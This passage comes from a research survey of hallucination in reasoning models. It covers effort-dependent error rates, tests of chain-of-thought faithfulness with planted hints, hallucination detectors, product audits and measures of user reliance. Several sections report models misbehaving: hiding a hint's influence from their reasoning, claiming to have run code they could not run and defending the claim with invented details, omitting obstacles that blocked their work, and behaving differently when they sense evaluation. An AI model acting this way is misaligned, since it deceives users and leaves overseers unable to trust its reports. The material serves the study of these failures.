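Models often gave more wrong answers when they reasoned more. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered incorrectly rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b between low and high reasoning effort. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

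Most of these changes came from models abstaining more or less often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer at higher effort, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in the rest. For the distilled model, 88.8% of such cases were abstentions. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at higher effort, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. A lower hallucination rate at high effort is therefore weak evidence that the model remembered more.

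One pair of traces shows how this can happen. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b in which year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model considered a few years and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it tried 2005 and "recalled" a list of that year's fellows that included his name, although it had no access to any list. It ended up fairly confident in a wrong answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, though a few traces can't establish how common it is or whether the invented list caused the final answer.

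With a limit of 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out before finishing and declined to answer. With 512, it finished and gave a confident wrong answer. Its error rate was low at the smaller limit because its thinking was cut off, not because its judgement was better.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same tendency on unanswerable questions. A larger thinking budget generally made models worse at abstaining, even though it raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

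Longer reasoning can still help a model remember. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), as Yu and colleagues describe it, found that extra computation let a fixed model recall more facts. It also found that traces containing a wrong fact led to correct answers less often. The wrong fact may have misled the model, but a hard question could also have caused both the wrong fact and the wrong answer. The researchers only observed the wrong facts, so separating these explanations would require inserting wrong facts into otherwise identical traces.

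Zhao and colleagues tested mostly small commercial models between June and August 2025, and only with short answers. Later results for Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, and for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard, also show little consistent benefit from extra effort.

### The matched test

These studies suggest a trade-off in which making a model better at reasoning makes it less reliable about facts. Yu and colleagues, whose survey covers work available by 30 August 2026, set out what it would take to establish one. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability that some intervention causes, and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. The intervention has a joint adverse effect if

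Δ*R* > *δ*<sub>R</sub> and Δ*F* < −*δ*<sub>F</sub>,

where *δ*<sub>R</sub> and *δ*<sub>F</sub> are the smallest gain and loss that matter, chosen before the experiment. The statistical evidence has to support both parts together. The comparison also has to be matched. If the intervention is a kind of training, both versions must start from the same base model and share all other training choices. If it is a setting such as thinking effort, the model and all other settings must stay the same. Both versions must answer the same questions and have the same graders.

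The survey applied this test to 58 sources, and none met it. That remained true when the reviewers dropped the requirements for preset thresholds and reported uncertainty. The studies fall short for different reasons:

- Yao and colleagues compared models whose data, rewards and training methods all differed.
- Chen and colleagues compared different models, which also gave answers with different amounts of detail.
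- Li and Ng changed training for reasoning and training for factuality together.
- Zhao and colleagues kept the model fixed in many comparisons, but they measured the amount of thinking and had no separate measure of reasoning ability.

This result leaves the trade-off unresolved, because failing to prove an effect doesn't prove that there isn't one. Suppose a matched experiment found that training raised reasoning scores by 8 points and lowered factual reliability by 3, with a margin of error of 4 points on the second figure. The true change in reliability could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 1. If the smallest loss that mattered was 2 points, the experiment would fail the test without showing that the training was harmless. Yu and colleagues make the same point about their own review, which is a curated selection of the literature and not a complete count.

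The test is also narrower than the everyday worry, because an intervention that increased wrong answers without improving reasoning would fail it but still leave users worse off. The 25-point rise in gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers is therefore still a real finding about that model and those questions. The loss of refusals in Song and colleagues' experiment is also a real finding. That experiment is close to the required design, but it measures responses to unanswerable problems rather than the truth of factual claims.

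The survey describes a missing experiment in which researchers would randomly assign copies of one base model to different rewards, such as one that scores only the final answer and one that also gives credit for abstaining. They would keep the data, amount of computing and training method the same and repeat each run several times. Then they would count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions, since a model can improve on any one of these while getting worse on the others.

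## Studies of the written reasoning and of models' reports on their own work

The comparisons so far mostly graded final answers. A reader who can see the reasoning trace can also ask whether its steps are right and whether they explain the answer.

### Errors inside a trace

An error can enter a trace as an unsupported premise or as an invalid step from a sound premise. Yu and colleagues give graph-colouring puzzles as an example of the first. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Some models invent a link that isn't in the puzzle and then reason correctly about the wrong network, so checking the logic of each step would not reveal the error.

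In their worked example of an invalid step, the calculation requires 1024 mod 33, the remainder after dividing 1024 by 33. Since 33 × 31 = 1023, the remainder is 1, but the trace gives 29. The trace also gets three more remainders wrong and reuses them in later products. Such errors can carry forward. For example, squaring the correct remainder gives 1, while squaring 29 gives 841, which leaves a remainder of 16. The model's answer follows from the faulty steps, so a reader who checked only whether the answer matched the trace would see no problem. Correcting only the final number would leave the derivation wrong.

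An answer can also contradict its trace. In another of the survey's cases, a question asks which of three statements are enough to identify a number. The model correctly shows in its trace that the first statement, combined with either of the others, gives 43. It then treats the second and third as sufficient together, although both mean only that the first digit is one more than the second, which is also true of 32 and 54. No later step uses this mistake. The model also chooses option C, which conflicts with its valid results, when the correct option is E. A grader who looked only at the answers would mark both this case and the remainder case wrong, but the remainder case needs a corrected calculation, while this one needs a check that the chosen option matches the reasoning.

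Finding the first mistake takes skill even with the full trace. When two members of Yu's laboratory independently labelled 48 traces, they agreed in 41 of them on where the first error was or that there was none. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.86 for reused errors, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary user reading a long trace on an unfamiliar subject would probably do worse. Not every error affects the answer, because a model may abandon a bad line of reasoning first.

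A correct answer can also follow from a bad argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 for this on 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. In one problem, the task is to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. Its answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

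The researchers used a language model to flag such jumps in correct answers, then reviewed the flagged responses by hand. The rate of jumps was about 17 percentage points lower overall in thinking models than in their counterparts. Jumps tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers reran the affected problems, 65% of the new attempts contained a jump, compared with a base rate of 18.8%. The strongest models made these jumps even though they labelled the same steps as clearly illogical in a separate conversation.

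### Tests with planted hints

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint, using questions from the exam-style benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned this in its traces less than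 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026, using 498 questions. Five of the hints added text to the question, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace treated the hint as something the answer depended on. It found that 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain phrases, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

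| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
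| Answer obtained by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The quoted hints are paraphrases.) The results of the two methods differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly every trace mentions the professor, but the Claude judge classified only about half as presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the phrase-and-panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh under the Claude judge, at 68.3%.

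DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost twice the 39% it scored in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. So neither figure is a fixed property of R1. Model size had almost no linear relationship with the scores.

The lowest figure in the table may also be too low. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so the counts include any switches that would have happened anyway. There were 186 switches with the sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidental, those traces had no influence from the hint to mention, and the rate among the rest could be around 50%.

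A model may also mention a hint in its trace or omit it depending on whether the hint looks improper. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Users who give a model a helpful hint therefore can't assume that the trace will show its effect.

### Contradictions on ordinary questions

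Few users put misleading hints in their questions, so Arcuschin and colleagues also tested faithfulness on plainly worded ones. They built 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", whose correct answers must be opposite, and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models.

One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each trace looks reasonable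 alone, but together they suggest that a leaning towards "no", which neither mentions, influenced the answers.

A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type. The correct answer to the version it got wrong more often had to go against that leaning. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, had the highest rate, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%. These rates aren't comparable with those from the hint tests, because Young's percentages cover only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while these cover all the pairs, including those the model got right.

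Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly when its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, while the share of questions on which it gave at least one "unknown" response fell from 27.1% to 6.5%. About 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful at the larger budget included an "unknown" response at the smaller one. In the longer traces, the model invented reasons to answer, much as gpt-oss-20b did when it "recalled" a list of fellows at high effort.

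Some of these contradictions may have a more innocent explanation: rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and the trace may then report those facts faithfully. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film, so this could account for about half of them. It can't explain another 18%, in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers also found that a model's internal state partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began. They conclude that a trace is better for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one. This fits the Putnam results too, since a visible gap in an argument is a reason for doubt even though the absence of one is little evidence that the argument is right.

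### What a summary or a bare answer leaves out

Users often see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same hint experiment to estimate what they miss. In 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, Young searched the reasoning trace and the answer separately for words such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
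|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader would find a sign of the hint in about a third of cases from the answers alone, and in almost nine out of ten with the full traces. The gap varies greatly between models. The trace-only share was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed a hint 819 times and never used any of the words in its answers.

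*Lie to Me* describes this gap as models suppressing what they recognize, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so it was reasonable to reply with just an option and little explanation. The word search is also more likely to find matches in the traces because they typically run to thousands of tokens. Some of its search terms, such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", can easily appear in a long text that has nothing to do with the hint. The true gap may therefore be smaller. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who received only the answer didn't learn about the hint.

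A summary reveals more than the bare answer and less than the full trace, but neither of Young's papers measures how much. In the remainder example, a summary might include the final product but omit the line containing 29. Yu and colleagues point out that if the reasoning is hidden altogether, the reader can still compare the answer with outside sources and inspect any record of the model's actions, such as its searches.

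Yu and colleagues cite evidence that disclosing a model's reasoning affects how often the model abstains. Training a model to keep its reasoning traces short can remove the clues that a monitor relies on, with little loss of accuracy.

### Reasoning and automatic detectors

Automatic detectors look for signs of hallucination in a model's output or internal state, so reasoning that changes either can affect detection. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The pilot experiment used the probability a model gave its chosen option to detect hallucinations. AUROC, given here as a percentage, measures how well that probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

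| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | AUROC, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 86.0% → 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 71.8% → 64.2% |

With reasoning, the models made fewer errors, but the probabilities they gave to wrong answers were closer to those they gave to correct ones. Fewer errors may still get past a detector. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama's error rate fell from 9.5% to 2.3%, so a detector that missed every error with reasoning would let fewer through than one that caught half of the errors without it. The narrower gap in probability matters more to someone judging a particular answer, because high confidence is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

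The main experiment compared eight detection methods across several models, question sets and ways of prompting for reasoning. Detection got worse with reasoning prompts in 440 of 768 combinations, or 57%. If reasoning made no difference, about half would get worse by chance. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which uses a model to judge its own answers, got worse in 68 of its 96 combinations. EigenScore, which compares several answers to the same question, got worse in 48 of 96.

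One example shows why step-by-step reasoning can make a model's self-assessment less reliable. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model reasoning this way gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The model still named the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 repeated attempts, and the disagreement among its answers was a useful warning. The experiments used open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effect is in current commercial systems.

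In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models detect hallucinations. They gave each detector a question, a source text and an answer, and asked whether the source supported the answer. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, from 71.9% to 83.0%. At its default setting with reasoning, Lynx-8B caught 82.9% of hallucinations but flagged 17.3% of supported answers.

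That many false alarms would be a nuisance in a product, so the researchers raised the threshold until at most 1% of sound answers triggered one. Lynx-8B then caught 35.4% of hallucinations with reasoning and 46.5% without. The gap was smaller for the larger Lynx-70B, which caught 52.7% with reasoning and 55.9% without. If Lynx-8B checked 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated, it would catch about 41 hallucinations and wrongly flag about 164 sound answers at the default setting with reasoning. At the strict setting, it would catch about 18 with reasoning or 23 without, and wrongly flag at most about 10.

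The cause is again overconfidence. In a related safety test, a detector examined a harmless request for a video script about earning money with AI tools. It first estimated a 9% probability that the request was unsafe, but the estimate rose to 99% as it wrote about scams and vulnerable people. When mistakes have the same extreme scores as correct verdicts, no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each. Asking the detector to state its confidence in words worked badly, catching nothing at the 1% limit on several test sets.

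### False reports of work done

Models also misreport their own actions. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, found that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When questioned, the model defended these claims with invented details, in one case saying that it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. One of Transluce's suggested explanations is that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it made up a plausible account when asked how it had obtained a result.

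Missing material can have a similar effect. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025, it described a test using chart questions with the images removed. o3 usually gave a confident answer about the missing image, while GPT-5 seldom did. Such an answer has no source to be faithful to, and it falsely implies that the model looked at an image.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of misreported work. The first gives the model a task that would normally need web search, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The second test covers coding tasks and counts misleading claims in the final response, such as falsely saying that the model completed an action, ran a check or is still working in the background. Sol's rate of misleading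 claims was four times Astra's.

These ratios show progress between two models but not how often users will encounter the problem. A tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. Rates in ordinary use should therefore be lower.

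OpenAI's next release did worse on a related behaviour. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A new model may therefore report its work less fully than its predecessor, and how fully it reports may also depend on the product it runs in.

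OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behaviour. Under Yu and colleagues' standard, an omission alone isn't deception, but the effect on the user is the same whether or not it counts as such. Someone who receives a report meant to cover three files, when the model could open only two, may check every sentence and find it true without learning that the third file is missing. A log of the files the model opened, the searches it ran and the commands it completed would show the gap, even if the product hides the reasoning.

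## Observations of products in use

Most of these tests use questions that researchers chose or wrote, often because models get them wrong. How often people encounter a hallucination also depends on what they ask, which model answers and whether it searches the web. The closest evidence on everyday use comes from companies, which can grade answers in real conversations, and from journalists and academics who put everyday questions to the finished products.

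### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it used prompts typical of ChatGPT production traffic to grade four models with web browsing on. It reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
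| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made wrong claims about half as often as gpt-5-main, the fast version. The two are separate models, and the thinking one may also have searched more, so the difference can't be attributed to thinking alone. More surprisingly, o3 did about as well on everyday prompts with browsing as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason, even though o3's 33% hallucination rate on PersonQA had helped start the worry about reasoning models.

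A ChatGPT user could not count on getting the best of these rates because, according to OpenAI, smaller "mini" versions took over once the user reached the usage limit.

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.2, using a language model with web access to find the errors. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had a major error. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

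Both system cards include results for GPT-5 Thinking, but its two error rates moved in opposite directions between them. The share of its claims that were wrong fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A real change in accuracy would normally move both rates the same way, so the prompts, the grader or the method of counting claims probably changed. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the figures from the two cards as a trend.

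OpenAI also described the GPT-5.2 results in two ways. The system card says the model performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, says responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both descriptions are fair, since the share of responses with errors fell by about three percentage points.

The launch figure comes from the highest reasoning effort with search on, a better setup than many users will get. According to the post, the models that detected the errors can also make mistakes. These mistakes matter more as error rates fall. If a grader wrongly rejects one true claim in 200, it adds half a percentage point to the measured error rate, which is most of a 0.8% rate. It may also miss errors on subjects that the web covers badly.

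### From claims to whole answers

A low error rate per claim can still mean a fairly high error rate per answer. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 claims in an answer are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such answers contain at least one error. The same is true of about 5% of answers with five claims and 63% of reports with 100 claims.

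In practice, errors cluster within responses. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM to questions about a set of documents. Twelve contained hallucinations, usually several, with an average per affected response of 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because a model that misreads a document early on will tend to build on the misreading.

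When errors cluster, fewer answers contain any. A hundred answers of 20 claims each, with 1% of the claims wrong, contain 20 wrong claims. If these come in groups of four, they affect only five answers, instead of about 18 if they were scattered at random. Each faulty answer then has four errors, which makes it much worse than a reader who expects one error would think.

The GPT-5 figures don't fit the simple calculation either. Gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response and got 4.5% of them wrong. If those errors were independent, they would affect 29% of responses, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. The response figure counts only major errors, and some errors probably cluster, though the published numbers don't show how much each contributes. Comparisons between products therefore depend on which rate each company quotes. The rate per claim is more useful to someone who takes one fact from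 a response, while someone who forwards the whole response needs the rate per response.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured whether the new model made any error, and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings, so people who want a quick answer should benefit most. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna also improved on their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

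OpenAI warns that error rates on this set should be much higher than in ordinary use. The set consists of questions that a model has already answered incorrectly. Suppose a model makes a factual error in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and users flag 50 of those conversations. Its error rate is 5% across all the conversations but 100% across the flagged ones.

This selection can also make a new model look better than it is. If two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, but on different ones, the second will look far better on a set made of the first model's failures, although neither is more accurate overall. If Sol's own users supplied some of the flagged conversations, part of Astra's lead could come from this effect. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set would seldom include an error like a wrong birthday for a stranger.

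Rerunning a broad sample of past work avoids relying on users to spot mistakes. OpenAI did this with 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor check the models' reasoning for misbehaviour. The monitor raised minor flags on 19.67% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.80% for GPT-6 Sol, with concealed uncertainty and deception among the categories that fell most. These figures also include ignored instructions and other faults, so they aren't hallucination rates. The reruns also weren't quite the same as real use, since GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 4.76% of them, compared with 0.75% of the original traffic.

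### Astra's changing hallucination rate

The percentage OpenAI advertised for Astra comes from a different test. On the afternoon of the launch, this rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that both had returned to their original values by the following evening.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. That is about as large as Astra's score. The gap between Astra and Sol was more stable than Astra's score, with Astra's rate 8 points below Sol's in the first version and 7.4 points below in the second.

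Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. That number would help show whether the change was due to chance. With 200 items, 4.2% is about eight errors and 2% is four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 5,000 items, the counts would be 210 and 100, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

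The figure also probably doesn't measure factual errors in general. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the "internal hallucination benchmark" under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In the text, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it can do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so this is probably the same test. If so, falsely claiming to have a tool would count against a model's score, but giving the wrong date for a battle would not.

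### Audits of news answers

Outside auditors have no access to users' conversations, but they can report exactly which questions they asked. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using 30 core questions that audiences had asked. They rated 2,709 responses from May and June 2025.

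At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the responses. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 45% figure is therefore not a hallucination rate, although people often quote it as one. Gemini also accounts for much of it, with a significant issue in 76% of its responses, nearly always with sourcing, while the other three products together had one in about 34%. All four products had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

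The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would do that, and it gave the assistants extra chances to attribute something wrongly. The rate of significant issues also varied with the type of question. Excluding sourcing issues, it was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing in the news.

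The BBC had run a similar test on responses from December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU treats this as a rough indication because some of the method had changed. Three of the four products were also tested in paid versions the first time and free versions the second, which would tend to understate any improvement.

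In its press release, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The closest counterpart from 2026 is *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Over two weeks in February, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

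Multiple-choice questions are easier than the questions users ask. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, which would put the best of them a little under 80%. Average accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five services.

A small mistake in the question reduced accuracy far more. The researchers altered one detail in some of the US and Canadian questions, such as who had said something. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% on the multiple-choice questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and often found the correct facts anyway. People often misremember names and merge events, so a 95% score on well-formed questions is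 a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle a muddled one.

### Inventions, bad sources and other people's falsehoods

These audits combine errors with different causes, and some of the errors are inventions. When asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors went on strike, Perplexity produced one quotation from the Unite union and another from the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also reworded a real quotation from the union's leader. In the EBU audit, 12% of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotes had a significant problem with them, though this figure includes altered and misattributed quotes as well as invented ones.

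Other answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, weeks after his death, even though Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Copilot also told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That article may well have been right when published, so checking that the link worked would not have exposed the error.

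An answer can be true and still fail on sourcing. ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, for its claim about the pope, which would have been a sourcing failure even if the claim had been true. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a real satirical radio programme as evidence, though the programme was no basis for a serious answer.

The Stanford audit traced most errors to the search stage. It attributed 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers to a failure to find relevant material and 32.7% to answering from a different source on the same topic. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. This counted as wrong under the answer key, but the chatbot had not made the number up, and the mismatch doesn't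 show which source is right. When the chatbots did find the right source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

A chatbot can also repeat someone else's false claim. Its answer may then match the page it cites, so training it to stick to its sources would not help. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measured this in August 2025 in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*. Chatbots repeated false claims from the news 35% of the time, almost double the rate of a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

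The headline omits that corrections must also have risen, from about 51% to 65%, if each reply either repeated the claim, corrected it or declined to answer. As a share of the answers given, repetition rose from roughly 26% to 35%. The chatbots therefore became less reliable when they answered, but a good part of the increase in repetition came from answering questions they used to decline.

A year later the results were better, at least for some products. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than the search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false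 claims about China 53% of the time. These tests covered different products and claims, so they don't establish a trend.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published less favourable results that August. It asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave it misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published an article correcting the claim. The chatbots' searches may not have found those articles. Full Fact picks its subjects because they mislead people, so its results apply to viral falsehoods and not to questions in general.

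For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same ordinary civic questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and assessed the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. The usual errors were presenting old policies as current and applying rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. Some answers also changed from one day to the next, which an audit that asks each question once would miss.

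### Why product data and benchmarks disagree

The gap between the two kinds of evidence can be large. With search on, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode had an average hallucination rate of 38.2% on HalluHard, while Aigazine's figure for the model's wrong claims on ChatGPT prompts is 0.8%. Both figures could be correct. HalluHard's questions are about specialist law, medicine and research, whereas everyday conversations include many claims that any good model gets right. HalluHard also fails a true claim if the cited source doesn't support it, while OpenAI's grader checks only for factual errors. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running both graders on the same answers.

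Benchmarks can also make a product look better than it is in use, as the Stanford audit found when it altered the questions. A company's sample of real prompts should include muddled questions in their natural proportion, but a single average doesn't show how badly a model does on them, or how results differ between users. A lawyer's request for citations on an obscure point is much closer to HalluHard's questions than to the average ChatGPT conversation, so the lawyer should expect far more errors than the production figures suggest.

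## Experiments on how people judge answers

The harm a false answer does depends partly on whether the reader accepts it. To measure how well people tell true answers from false ones, experimenters show them both kinds and record which they accept.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The user accepts 85 of the right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 7/10 or 70%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 5/90 or about 6%. Of the 92 answers the user accepts, 7 (7.6%) are wrong. The 70% and the 7.6% are based on the same seven mistakes, so a headline that gives one figure should also give the other.

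The table compares this user with two others. The suspicious user randomly rejects one in five of the answers the original user would have accepted. The discerning user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
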